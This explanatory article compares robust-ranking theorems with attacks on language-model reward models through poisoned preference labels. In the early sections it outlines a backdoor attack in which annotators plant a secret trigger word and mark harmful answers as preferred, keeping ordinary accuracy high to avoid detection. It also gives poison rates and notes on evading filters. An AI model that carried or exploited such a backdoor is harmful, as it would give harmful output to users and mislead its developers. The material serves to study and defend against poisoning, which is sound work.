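# How much poisoned preference data it takes: robust ranking theory and attacks on language-model reward models

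## Preference labels, reward models and what a poison rate counts

Preference data record which of two options somebody likes better. Statisticians use these comparisons to rank tennis players, political candidates or kinds of sushi, and AI developers use them to teach language models which answers people want. Much of the data comes from paid strangers working online. Nobody can check a preference against a correct answer, so a dishonest contributor can submit false ones without being easily caught. Deliberately submitting false preferences is data poisoning, and the poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls.

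Research on ranking and research on language models suggest very different limits on the poison rate a learning method can tolerate. Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, proved that their ranking algorithm works as long as fewer than half of voters are malicious. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, poisoned 0.5% of the preference labels used to train a reward model, the network that scores a language model's answers. On prompts containing a secret word, the reward model then scored the harmful answer higher more often than not.

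The two figures are compatible even though they are a hundredfold apart, because the first is a share of voters and the second is a share of labels. The theorem is also about protecting a whole ranking, while the attacker in the experiment wanted one particular change in behaviour.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Both lines of work lean on the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each item has a score s, and the chance that item A beats item B depends only on the difference between their scores:

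P(A beats B) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))] = σ(s(A) − s(B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A has a score of 1.1 and B a score of 0, A wins about 75% of the time. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change this probability, so comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant. Analysts usually choose the constant that makes the scores sum to zero.

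For n items, the model has only n − 1 free parameters, compared with n(n − 1)/2 for an arbitrary table of pairwise probabilities. But it cannot represent circular preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

Repeated comparisons of the same items give some protection against false labels. Suppose 100 honest people compare A and B, and 75 choose A. The best-fitting gap between their scores is log(75/25), about 1.10. If an attacker flips five of the votes for A, the gap falls to log(70/30), about 0.85, and A still leads. The attacker would have to flip 25 votes, a quarter of the total, to erase A's lead.

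### From a score per item to a reward model

Responses from a language model rarely collect a hundred votes each. A prompt may appear in the data only once, with two responses that only one annotator judges. In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, the person who wrote each prompt also picked the better of the two responses. A separate score for every response would be useless, because the next user will ask something else.

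Developers instead learn a function r(prompt, response). The probability formula stays the same, with r in place of s. In practice r is a neural network, often the language model itself with an extra layer that outputs a single number. All prompts share the network's parameters, so r can score responses that nobody has compared, but a false label on one response can also shift the scores of many others.

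Training minimises the following loss, where x is the prompt:

Loss = − average over pairs of log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

The loss is small when the chosen response outscores the rejected one by a wide margin. A label flip swaps the chosen and rejected responses without changing their texts, which reverses the sign of the margin. For a pair that the model already orders correctly by a margin of 3, the loss is about 0.05 with the correct label and 3.05 with the flipped one. The gradient, which determines how strongly the pair changes the margin during training, is about twenty times larger with the flipped label. At first, therefore, a false label that contradicts what the model has learned affects training far more than a correct label that confirms it.

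Preferences depend only on the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone.

Honest labels are noisy too. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, reports that its labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports average agreement of about 63% between the company's researchers and their crowdworkers. With this much disagreement, a reviewer who just looks for odd choices is very unlikely to spot malicious labels that make up half a percent of the data.

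### From the reward model to the language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the reward model as a stand-in for the annotators. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues describe, a language model first learns to imitate answers written by people. The developers then collect comparisons and fit a reward model. In the last stage the language model writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. The goal of this last stage is to maximise

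average of r(x, y) − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where y is a response the model has written. The KL term measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from where it started, and β sets the price of moving. Without that penalty the model could drift towards text on which the reward model's scores mean little.

An attacker among the annotators can influence the language model only indirectly by this route. The attacker's false labels shape the reward model, which then scores responses the attacker has never seen. Rando and Tramèr assume that developers reuse the annotators' prompts in the PPO stage, so prompts containing the secret word also appear there.

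Direct preference optimization, or DPO, leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective above and show that the reward it implies can be written in terms of the language model that is best for it:

r(x, y) = β log [ new model's probability of y / starting model's probability of y ] + a term in x alone

The last term cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards. Substituting the rest into the reward-model loss gives a loss for the language model itself, so developers can train it directly on the preference pairs. A poisoned pair then affects the language model without a separate reward model in between.

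### What attackers can do and what they want

The most restricted attacker can only flip labels. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) study this attacker in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* and cap the number of flips. They argue that a malicious person can pose as an annotator, bribe one or infect one's device, but can rarely change the items being compared, and that each of these methods has limited reach or a cost. In *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* (2022), a paper on attacks against ranking algorithms, the attacker can also add and delete comparisons.

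An attacker who controls a voter controls everything that voter submits. Datar and colleagues call such voters Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for participants who may behave in any way. In their model, these voters know the true scores, the honest votes and the algorithm, and they can coordinate. They cannot choose which items to judge, because the algorithm draws voters at random for each item and fixes the assignment before any votes arrive.

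The annotator in Rando and Tramèr's experiment does not need to know the other labels or how the training works, and cannot write the responses, which come from a model. But the annotator writes the prompt and can put a trigger in it, such as a secret word, before marking the more harmful response as the better one. The attack that succeeded at 0.5% therefore came from a far less informed attacker than the one the theorem protects against, so superior knowledge cannot explain why the experimental figure is so low. The freedom to choose where the false labels fall is a more likely explanation.

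Attackers also have different goals. Some want to reduce overall accuracy by making the model wrong about as many comparisons as possible. Wu and colleagues note that most earlier work on label flipping, which concerned classifiers, had this aim. The guarantee in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* also applies to this kind of attack, since it limits the combined error over all the scores.

A targeted attack promotes or demotes chosen items, regardless of its effect on the rest. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, so the person exploiting it has to poison the training data and then include the trigger when using the finished model.

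The attacker's aim determines which measurements can reveal the damage. If one in a thousand test prompts is targeted, an attack that succeeds on every targeted prompt lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A backdoor may not lower accuracy on ordinary test prompts at all, because they lack the trigger. Rando and Tramèr therefore test each reward model twice, on about 2,200 ordinary conversations and on the same conversations with the trigger added. Their attacker wants accuracy on the ordinary conversations to stay high, since a drop might reveal the backdoor.

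### Units of corruption

A poison rate means little unless the reader knows what it counts. Datar and colleagues count voters, while in most experiments on reward models the unit is a label or a labeled preference pair. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) counts corrupted comparisons. Datar and colleagues describe its setting as one in which some item pairs are wholly compromised and the others are clean.

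*Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) treats the data as a probability distribution over complete rankings. It measures an attack by the total variation distance between the honest and corrupted distributions, which is how much probability has moved from some rankings to others.

A small example shows how much these units can differ. Twenty people each rank five dishes. Each ranking gives 10 labels, one for each pair of dishes, so the dataset has 200 labels. Two different attacks each falsify four of them.

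| Attack | Voters | Labels changed | Item pairs touched | Ranking mass moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voter moves the top dish to last place | 5% (1 of 20) | 2% (4 of 200) | 40% (4 of 10) | 5% |
| Four voters make the same swap of two neighbouring dishes | 20% (4 of 20) | 2% (4 of 200) | 10% (1 of 10) | 20% |

The values within each column also depend on how they are counted. The single voter in the first attack controls 10 labels but changes only four, so the poison rate in labels is 5% if we count the labels the voter controls and 2% if we count only those changed. Total variation also has two conventions, and the one that counts the mass removed and the mass added separately would double the values in the last column. Goibert and colleagues appear to use this doubled convention, because the attack in one of their proofs moves a mass of ε/2 on a budget of ε.

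Counting corrupted item pairs gives an especially high percentage when many people judge each pair. If 5% of voters are malicious and 20 randomly drawn voters judge every pair, about 64% of the pairs receive at least one malicious vote (1 − 0.95²⁰). Datar and colleagues make the same kind of conversion when comparing their result with that of Agarwal and colleagues, treating a pair as corrupted once a Byzantine voter has judged it. This way of counting explains part of the difference between the corruption rates that the two theorems tolerate.

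For language models, the conversion between voters and labels matters more, because a few people may supply most of the labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data at one stage of Anthropic's collection. They averaged about 4% each, eight times the 0.5% at which Rando and Tramèr's attack on the reward model worked, so one dishonest worker among them could have supplied enough labels. The unit also changes when labelers rank several responses at once. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking.

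### The choice of denominator

The same poisoned pairs also give different rates depending on which data are counted in the total. Rando and Tramèr's 0.5% is 212 poisoned pairs out of roughly 42,500, the part of Anthropic's public preference data in which annotators judged harmlessness. (One line of their paper gives the rate as 0.05%, but the count and the results tables both fit 0.5%.) They poisoned only this part and trained their main reward models on it alone.

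Anthropic's paper describes a larger collection. The same base set has another 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness, so the 212 pairs are about 0.25% of the whole base set. Adding a second batch of 54,000 comparisons lowers the rate to 0.15%, and adding a third batch of 22,000 lowers it to 0.13% of some 162,000. The reported rate could therefore be almost four times smaller with no change to the attack.

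Only the 0.5% figure describes the data used to train the experiment's reward model. The smaller figures would apply if a developer trained on all the data at once, but the experiment did not test whether 212 pairs would still be enough in that larger mixture.

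## Theorems on when a consensus ranking breaks

If a share p of voters prefers A to B, an attacker who flips a share p − 1/2 of the votes produces a tie, and one more flip puts B ahead. Erasing the 75% majority in the earlier example therefore took a quarter of the votes. If only 52% prefer A, flipping 2% is enough for a tie. The share of false votes that a majority vote tolerates depends entirely on how strongly the honest voters agree, ranging from almost none when they are evenly split to almost half when they are unanimous.

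A ranking of many items contains many of these contests, some lopsided and some close. An attacker may want to change the result of only one or reverse the whole ranking, and the two goals can require very different amounts of poisoned data.

### Measuring the attack and the damage

In the setting of Goibert and colleagues, let P(R) be the share of honest voters who submit ranking R. The attacker replaces P with another distribution Q, and the total variation distance between them is

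TV(P, Q) = ½ × sum over all rankings R of |P(R) − Q(R)|

With the factor of ½, this is the share of ballots the attacker has to change.

The Kendall tau distance d measures the damage as the share of item pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. It is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for a ranking and its reverse. Four items form six pairs, so swapping two neighbours in a four-item ranking moves it by 1/6.

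The Kemeny consensus is the ranking with the smallest average Kendall tau distance to the voters' rankings. For two items, it is the majority's choice. For long lists, it is hard to compute because the problem is NP-hard.

The breakdown function combines the two distances. For every amount of damage δ, it gives the size of the smallest attack that can cause it:

ε*(δ) = the smallest ε for which some Q with TV(P, Q) ≤ ε moves the consensus by at least δ

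Statisticians usually report only the breakdown point, the value of this function when δ is infinite. That makes sense for something like an average salary. One false entry can raise the average by any amount, while the median stays within the range of the true salaries until about half the entries are false.

An infinite δ makes no sense for rankings, because no ranking can move further than a complete reversal. Every method would count as unbreakable, even one whose ranking a single ballot could reverse. (A reward model's margins are unbounded.) Setting δ just above zero doesn't solve the problem either, since it treats a swap of two nearly tied items as a total failure. Goibert and colleagues therefore argue for looking at the whole function of δ.

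The share of ballots an attacker must change can depend heavily on how much of the ranking they want to reverse, which a single number would not show. Suppose 52% of voters rank three dishes A, B, C and the other 48% rank them B, A, C. The consensus is A, B, C. An attacker who changes slightly more than 2% of the ballots can put B ahead of A, which reverses one pair in three. Reversing more pairs requires moving C up, which takes half the ballots because every honest voter puts C last. The breakdown function is therefore 2% for δ up to 1/3 and 50% beyond that.

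### Upper and lower bounds

Computing the breakdown function exactly would mean checking every possible attack, so Goibert and colleagues bound it from both sides. Write K for the Kemeny consensus of the honest votes and D(R) for the average distance between a ranking R and the honest ballots. Their upper bound is

ε⁺(δ) = min over F of max over N of [D(F) − D(N)] / [d(K, F) − d(K, N)]

Here F runs over the "far" rankings, at distance δ or more from K, and N over the "near" ones. The numerator is how much worse F fits the honest ballots than N does, and the denominator is how much further F lies from the consensus. The formula takes the maximum over N because the attacker has to make a far ranking beat every near one, and the minimum over F because the attacker can pick whichever far ranking requires the least poisoning.

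The proof uses one simple attack. It takes a mass of ε/2 away from the consensus ranking and puts it on the exact reverse. A ranking at distance a from K lies at distance 1 − a from the reverse, so its average distance to the ballots changes by

(ε/2)(1 − a) − (ε/2)a = (ε/2)(1 − 2a)

This is positive for rankings close to K, which now fit the ballots worse, and negative for distant ones, which fit better. If F is at distance a and N at distance b, F gains ε(a − b) on N. F ties with N when this gain equals its original disadvantage, D(F) − D(N), and solving for ε gives the ratio in the bound. The attack works only if enough voters originally submitted exactly K, so the theorem requires ε⁺(δ) to be at most 2P(K).

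The lower bound covers a wider class of methods. Any distance between rankings defines a median, the ranking with the smallest average distance to the ballots, and the Kemeny consensus is the median for Kendall tau. For any of these medians, with d and D now referring to the chosen distance, no attack smaller than the following can cause damage δ:

ε⁻(δ) = min over F of max over G of [D(F) − D(G)] / [max over R of (d(R, F) − d(R, G))]

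F again ranges over the far rankings, while G can be any ranking other than F. The new denominator is the largest gap that one ballot R can create between F and G, which limits how much each false ballot can help the attacker. An attack below ε⁻ fails whatever the false ballots contain, and one at or just above ε⁺ can succeed. The theorems don't determine whether an attack between these two thresholds can succeed.

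Both bounds include the mass removed and the mass added, so ε is twice the share of ballots changed. For two items, both bounds equal 2p − 1, where p is the majority's share of the vote. With a 75% majority, they equal 0.5, which means changing 25% of the votes, as in the direct calculation. If all voters submit the same ranking, both bounds equal 1 for any number of items, which means changing half the ballots.

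### Fragile and sturdy electorates

Goibert and colleagues plot their bounds for a distribution over rankings of four items. Changing less than 5% of this distribution can reverse at least half of the six pairs. If the plot follows the convention in their proofs, that means changing less than 2.5% of the ballots. They also compare the Kemeny consensus with medians based on two other distances, and none of the three is the most robust at every level of damage.

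Three further distributions show where the Kemeny consensus is weak:

| Honest votes | Cost of a small change | Cost of a full reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Spread almost evenly over all rankings | Very low | Very low |
| Almost all on one ranking | High | High |
| Almost all on two rankings that differ by one swap of neighbours | Very low | High |

The almost even spread is fragile because each ballot counts toward every pairwise comparison. If every pair splits 51 to 49, switching slightly more than 1% of the ballots from the consensus ranking to its reverse overturns every majority. The attacker does not need to corrupt more voters when the list has more items.

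In the electorate with two neighbouring rankings, as in the one with the three dishes, voters agree on nearly everything, but the consensus still has to put one of two close rivals first. Goibert and colleagues compare this to fake reviews on a recommendation site, where a seller can easily move a product above similar ones without changing the rest of the list.

### Allowing ties

If the weakness comes from having to order items that voters barely distinguish, an obvious remedy is to let those items tie. A ranking with ties is called a bucket ranking because it sorts items into ordered buckets and leaves the order within each bucket open. Searching directly for the best bucket ranking would be even harder than finding the Kemeny consensus. Four items have 24 strict rankings but 75 bucket rankings, and the gap widens quickly as the number of items grows.

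Goibert and colleagues instead start from an ordinary consensus ranking and merge close neighbours. Their method, Downward Merge, can merge neighbouring buckets only if the vote share for every pair of items in the merged bucket is within a threshold θ of 50%. It chooses the permitted merge with the largest deviation from 50%, and repeats until no permitted merge remains.

Choosing the largest rather than the smallest gives the method more possible outputs. In the paper's example, the consensus is A, B, C, D, and 52% of voters prefer B to C, 51% prefer C to D and 70% prefer B to D. A simpler algorithm that merges the closest pair first always starts by tying C and D, so it can never tie B and C while keeping D separate. Downward Merge does this with θ at two percentage points. Whether merging protects the closest contest depends on the threshold, however. At two points, the output still ranks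 C ahead of D on a 51% majority, so changing slightly more than 1% of the ballots can disturb it.

The tests of the method used distributions over four items. For the electorate with two neighbouring rankings, setting θ to five points raised robustness to nearly the best possible value, even for small amounts of damage. Setting θ to 50 points put all four items in one bucket, a result that no attack can break but that contains no information.

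To check how well each output still represented the voters, they measured its average distance from the voters' rankings. The Kemeny consensus is by definition the strict ranking with the smallest average distance. On electorates with two close rankings, Downward Merge made the output much more robust and increased this distance only negligibly. Results were similar for random distributions from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings. The method did not help on an almost unanimous electorate, where there is little need for it, or on an almost evenly spread one, where the Kemeny consensus is most fragile.

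Part of the gain depends on what counts as damage. The distance that Goibert and colleagues use for these experiments is zero when an attack only breaks a tie, though they also define a symmetrical distance that penalises broken ties. If the honest output ties A and B, an attacker who gets A listed first has done no damage by the first measure. That is reasonable for an analyst who can report a tie, but a website that must show one product at the top still has to pick between them.

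The experiments use short lists because the attacker can move votes among n! rankings, which is 24 for four items but more than 3.6 million for ten. The paper estimates the breakdown function with a randomised search for the smallest successful attack, and says the result is likely to be an overestimate. Downward Merge can handle longer lists, but measuring how much robustness it adds is much harder.

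### Borda and Copeland on a network

*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments, in which voters share a communication network with no central vote counter. Each voter turns a ranking into a list of numbers, and at each step two neighbours replace their lists with the average of the two. After enough exchanges, every voter holds roughly the overall average and can work out the consensus alone. The corrupted voters start with false rankings but otherwise follow the procedure.

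The paper applies this to two old voting rules that are much easier to compute than the Kemeny consensus. Borda orders items by their average position on the ballots. Copeland scores each item by the number of head-to-head majorities it wins minus the number it loses.

If each ballot is written as a vector of numbers, a lower bound on the breakdown function is r / (2L), where r is how far the average vector can move before the ranking changes and L is the greatest length a ballot vector can have. For Copeland, when honest preferences are sufficiently consistent, r is the margin m = |p − 1/2| of the closest pair, so the bound for n items is m / √(2n(n − 1)).

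The paper evaluates this under the Mallows model, in which honest rankings vary around a true one and each additional reversed pair multiplies a ranking's probability by a constant factor, set to 0.6 in the main robustness experiment. Honest voters then put two neighbouring items in the right order 62.5% of the time, so the closest margin is 12.5 points above an even split. The formula guarantees that Copeland tolerates about 2% corruption with five items and 0.6% with fifteen.

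This decline comes from the proof rather than from Copeland itself. Changing a share x of the ballots shifts the vote on any pair by at most x. No majority can flip until x reaches the smallest margin, so the Copeland ranking is safe up to 12.5% for any number of items. Borda's robustness does depend on the number of items, because a false ballot can place two close rivals further apart in a longer list and so shift their average positions more.

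Le Caillec and colleagues gave every corrupted voter the exact reverse of the true ranking and raised the corrupted share in steps from 1% to 45%. They ran 1,000 trials for each setting and recorded the lowest share at which at least one trial produced an error. The table gives that share after 7,500 exchanges, counting any ranking with at least one pair in the wrong order as an error.

| Items | Borda, 100 voters | Borda, 250 | Borda, 500 | Copeland, 100 voters | Copeland, 250 | Copeland, 500 |
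|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 6.5% | 12.0% | 1.0% | 6.5% | 10.2% |
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.7% | 12.0% | 1.0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 10.2% | 1.0% | 6.5% | 8.3% |
| 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% | 4.7% | 8.3% |

More voters make the ranking harder to break. In a very large electorate, reversed ballots would have to replace those of a random 20% of voters to erase a 62.5% majority, since 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. Small samples often have narrower margins. The standard error of each pair's vote share is nearly five points with 100 voters, compared with about two points with 500, so in a thousand trials some 100-voter samples will have almost no margin. The 1.0% entries are also the lowest rate tested, and some of those failures may be due more to chance than to the attack.

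The number of items has no consistent effect. With 250 voters, Borda's threshold falls from 6.5% for five items to 1.0% for ten, but with 500 voters it is highest for fifteen items. Reversed ballots are a weak test of Borda here because they keep neighbouring items next to each other. An attack on one close pair could change the ranking with fewer ballots, so these measurements don't show that Borda is safe on long lists.

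In another experiment, with 3,000 voters and seven items, both rules withstood much more corruption than the lower bound guarantees. Their thresholds were slightly lower after 20,000 exchanges than after 10,000, as the false rankings spread through the network.

Le Caillec and colleagues also compared the voting rules without a network, using 100 voters and eight items, with 30% of the rankings replaced. When the replacements were random, the Kemeny consensus got an average of 0.06 of the 28 pairs wrong, Copeland 0.07 and Borda 0.25. Low error is expected in this case because random ballots mostly cancel out.

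The paper reports errors of only 0.58, 0.59 and 0.91 pairs when the replacements were all exact reversals, which is hard to reconcile with the stated setup. Honest voters order neighbouring items correctly two thirds of the time. If exact reversals replace 30% of ballots, support for the correct order falls to 0.7 × 66.7%, or about 47%. Most neighbouring pairs should then have a majority for the wrong order, and the Kemeny consensus should typically get several pairs wrong.

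The share of corrupt voters that a consensus ranking can tolerate therefore depends on the closest margins and on how much damage counts as failure. It approaches half only when honest opinion is nearly unanimous or a theorem adds further assumptions. Datar and colleagues' guarantee for recovering scores, for example, assumes that honest votes follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the algorithm assigns voters at random.

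## Theorems on recovering item scores from corrupted comparisons

When honest votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, the odds for A against B and for B against C determine the odds for A against C. If the first two are both 2 to 1, the third must be 4 to 1. An analyst can use this redundancy to look for false votes. Scores are also easier to recover than a ranking, because an attacker can swap two nearly tied items while barely changing their scores.

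The theorems replace each score s with a weight, w = exp(s), so that A beats B with probability w(A) / [w(A) + w(B)], and rescale the weights to sum to 1. Datar and colleagues consider n items and K voters, of whom F are Byzantine. They select each possible pair for comparison with the same probability, which gives an Erdős–Rényi graph, a random network whose points are the items and whose links are the compared pairs. Each compared pair receives k votes, and an item's degree, d, is the number of links it has. Asking a voter about the same pair again doesn't help, because voters in the model repeat their first answer.

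### Rank Centrality

Datar and colleagues start from Rank Centrality, an algorithm by Negahban, Oh and Shah that estimates the weights with a random walk. From item i, the walker moves to a linked item j with probability

(share of votes that j won against i) / d_max

where d_max is the largest degree in the graph. Otherwise it stays where it is. The walker leaves weak items more readily than strong ones, so it spends more time on the strong ones. The share of time it spends on each item in the long run is that item's estimated weight.

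Suppose A, B and C have weights in the ratio 4:2:1, and voters compare all three pairs. With accurate vote shares, the walker moves from A to B with probability 1/6 and from B to A with probability 1/3. These moves balance when it spends twice as long on A as on B. The other pairs balance in the same way, so the long-run shares are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, which are exactly the true weights. (The formula that Datar and colleagues print sends the walker towards the loser, which would turn the ranking upside down. Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, describe the direction used here.)

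Real vote shares are noisy, but with honest voters the error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / (k × d)), so an analyst can make the estimates as accurate as needed by collecting more votes.

Malicious votes don't average out in this way. If 10% of voters always choose the weaker item, A's share against B falls from 66.7% to 60%, and its share against C falls from 80% to 72%. Rank Centrality then gives weights of about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20 instead of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The ranking is still correct, but the relative error (the length of the error vector divided by the length of the true weight vector) is 16%. Collecting more votes can't remove this error, because 10% of the new votes are malicious too.

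Datar and colleagues prove that when a constant fraction of voters is malicious, the same strategy leaves an error that does not vanish for some weights. The malicious voters need to know only which item in each pair is weaker. The theorem gives only a weak lower bound on the error. If the largest weight is twice the smallest and 20% of voters are malicious, the bound for a large number of items is about 0.07%. In the experiments described below, this strategy produced an error of 31% with 20% malicious voters.

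### Filtering the voters

Byzantine Spectral Ranking removes suspicious votes before running Rank Centrality. For each item, it draws k voters at random and has each compare the item with all d of its neighbours in the graph. It records each voter's answers as a list of +1s and −1s, depending on whether the item won each comparison.

A single total can miss a dishonest voter, because someone who falsely favours the item against ten neighbours and falsely marks it down against ten others could end up with an ordinary sum. The algorithm therefore recomputes the total for every way of reversing the signs of some answers, which gives 2^d totals per voter. In some of these totals, all twenty false answers push in the same direction.

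For each pattern, the algorithm takes the median of the voters' totals. Most honest totals fall close to their expected value, and so does the median as long as honest voters are in the majority. A total is suspicious if it lies more than 5δ from the median, where

δ = √(Q × d × log k / 2)

and Q is a constant of at least 1. If more than about 8 × d_max voters have suspicious totals for the same pattern, the algorithm discards their votes on that item. Some honest votes go too, but the proof limits the honest voters lost to a sixth of k.

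The filter is meant to limit the damage, not to find every malicious voter. A voter who lies without affecting the totals much does little harm and may have cast useful votes elsewhere. Up to about 8 × d_max voters, a share of the k voters proportional to d_max/k, can still give wildly false answers without triggering the filter. Any other malicious voter can shift a total by a small multiple of δ, a fraction of the d answers proportional to √(log k / d). Both quantities become small when there are many neighbours and even more voters.

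Flipping 2% of the votes on a pair erases a 52% majority, and malicious voters who lie only about that pair will pass the filter and can reverse its result. The method can still tolerate nearly half the voters being malicious because each item's score depends on d comparisons, so one false result moves it only slightly.

Checking every sign pattern is very slow. A faster version divides each item's neighbours into buckets of about log₂ n and checks the patterns within each bucket, which cuts the running time to order n².

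### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem of Datar and colleagues states that, with high probability,

relative error ≤ 480 × b^(5/2) × max( d_max/k, √(log k / d_min) )

where b is the largest weight divided by the smallest and d_min is the smallest degree. It applies when F is at most (1 − ε)K/2 and k is at least 18 × d_max/ε². Tolerating more malicious voters therefore takes many more votes. If 40% of voters are malicious, every pair needs 450 × d_max votes. At 49%, it needs 45,000 × d_max.

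The constant 480 makes the bound very weak. An analyst who ignores the votes and gives every item the same weight always has a relative error below 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1 too. Even with b = 1, this requires

d_min > 480² × log k = 230,400 × log k

and k > 480 × d_max. Combining the two conditions, voters would have to compare each item with about five million others, and each pair would need about 2.4 billion votes. There would also be nothing to rank, since b = 1 means that all the weights are equal. If the best item beats the worst 75% of the time, b is 3 and the minimum degree rises by a factor of 243, to about 56 million × log k.

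The bound for the faster version has √(log log n / log n) in place of the second term. At b = 1, this bound falls below 1 only when the number of items is about 1.5 million digits long.

The filter also has limited practical use with the thresholds from its proof. Datar and colleagues calculate that the fast version cannot remove anyone until there are about 1.18 × 10²¹ items, so with fewer items it gives the same answer as ordinary Rank Centrality. They attribute this to a proof that covers every possible attack and to loose steps in the analysis they built on. In their experiments, they used much stricter thresholds.

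### Measured performance

The main experiments had 200 items with weights drawn between 1 and 100 before rescaling. Each item had about 106 neighbours, and each pair received 100 votes. That is far fewer than the theorem requires, and its formula would give an error bound in the millions. The table shows the results when 30% of voters were malicious, the highest rate tested. Kendall's tau correlation is 1 when the estimated order matches the true one and about 0 when the two are unrelated.

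| Malicious strategy | Error, Rank Centrality | Error, filtered | Tau, Rank Centrality | Tau, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one random order | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Always choose the weaker item | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Vote honestly, then flip the answer | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Choose at random between honest voting and the weaker item | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

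The filter works best against voters who always choose the weaker item, since their answers differ most from honest ones. It does worst against voters who all follow the same random order, although this attack requires no knowledge of the true scores. When 20% of voters did this, the error with the filter fell from 0.133 to 0.094 as the number of items and the number of votes per pair both grew from 50 to 250, while Rank Centrality's error stayed at 0.27.

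Datar and colleagues got less consistent results on real preferences, using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. When 20% of voters reversed the true order, filtering cut the error from 0.37 to 0.17. When the malicious voters followed a random order instead, filtering raised the error slightly, from 0.24 to 0.27. The comparison favours Rank Centrality, because they used its output on the clean data as the true scores.

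None of these strategies targets the filter. A colluding attacker who knew the thresholds could keep each false voter just inside them, and the experiments don't measure how much damage that would do. They also don't show how the method performs between 30% and 50%, where the theorem still guarantees success for large enough datasets.

### Why one half is the limit

Datar and colleagues also prove that, in general, no algorithm can tolerate corruption of more than half the voters. Suppose 50 of 100 voters behave as if the first half of the items were better, and the other 50 behave as if the second half were better. Either group could be the honest one, and the votes look the same in both cases, so an algorithm has to treat both cases the same way.

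Suppose an algorithm recovers the true weights with probability above one half in each case. Two events that each have probability above one half must sometimes happen together, so the algorithm would sometimes produce weights close to both sets of true weights, which is impossible because the two sets are far apart. If malicious voters outnumber honest ones, the extra malicious voters can all give the same fixed answer, which reduces the problem to an even split.

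More votes would not help, because both groups can supply as many as the analyst wants. The theorem only rules out a method that works for all possible weights and whose error shrinks to zero as the number of items grows. A guess could still be right half the time, and an analyst who knew that a few particular voters were honest could tell which group to trust.

### Corrupted item pairs

Agarwal and colleagues let the attacker delete item pairs, add new ones, and wholly corrupt existing ones. For their exact results, they assume each pair has so many honest comparisons that its win rate equals the Bradley–Terry probability.

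Whether an analyst can recover the weights then depends on where the corrupted pairs are. A cut divides the items into two groups, and a pair crosses the cut if its items are in different groups. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the data determine the true weights uniquely if and only if, for every cut, more honest pairs than corrupted pairs cross it.

The example has five items and seven compared pairs. Three of the pairs compare item 1 or 2 with one of the other items, and the attacker falsifies only those three comparisons.

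| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Weight implied by the false data | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The attack moves item 1 from last place to second and item 2 to first, yet all seven results fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so an analyst would find no inconsistency. They fit because the four honest results only compare items within the same group, and the attack doesn't change the ratios of weights within each group.

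The true weights can be recovered if honest pairs form a majority across every cut. Any two different sets of weights split the items into groups within which the two sets agree on the ratios. A pair that crosses between groups can match at most one of the sets. The true weights match every honest pair, so they match most of the pairs that cross between groups.

Corrupting a tiny fraction of pairs can break the honest-majority condition when few pairs link two large groups of items. Suppose voters compare all the pairs within each of two groups of 100 items, but only three pairs between the groups. Falsifying two of those three corrupts most of the pairs between the groups, but only about 0.02% of all 9,903 pairs. Agarwal and colleagues found that one corrupted pair was enough to break the condition in real datasets of comparisons between GIFs and between YouTube videos.

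Random graphs have no such bottlenecks. For a sufficiently dense Erdős–Rényi graph, the theorem gives a sharp threshold of one quarter. The true weights are identifiable with high probability if the attacker corrupts at most 1/4 − ε of each item's pairs, but some attack makes them unidentifiable if the attacker can corrupt up to 1/4 + ε. The threshold is one quarter because, when the items are split into two random halves, about half of each item's pairs cross the cut, and the attacker has to corrupt slightly more than half of those.

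This limit applies to each item separately. A limit on total corruption would offer much less protection, because the attacker could concentrate on one item. With 1,000 items and every pair compared, falsifying 500 of one item's 999 pairs, about 0.1% of the whole dataset, is enough to make its weight unidentifiable.

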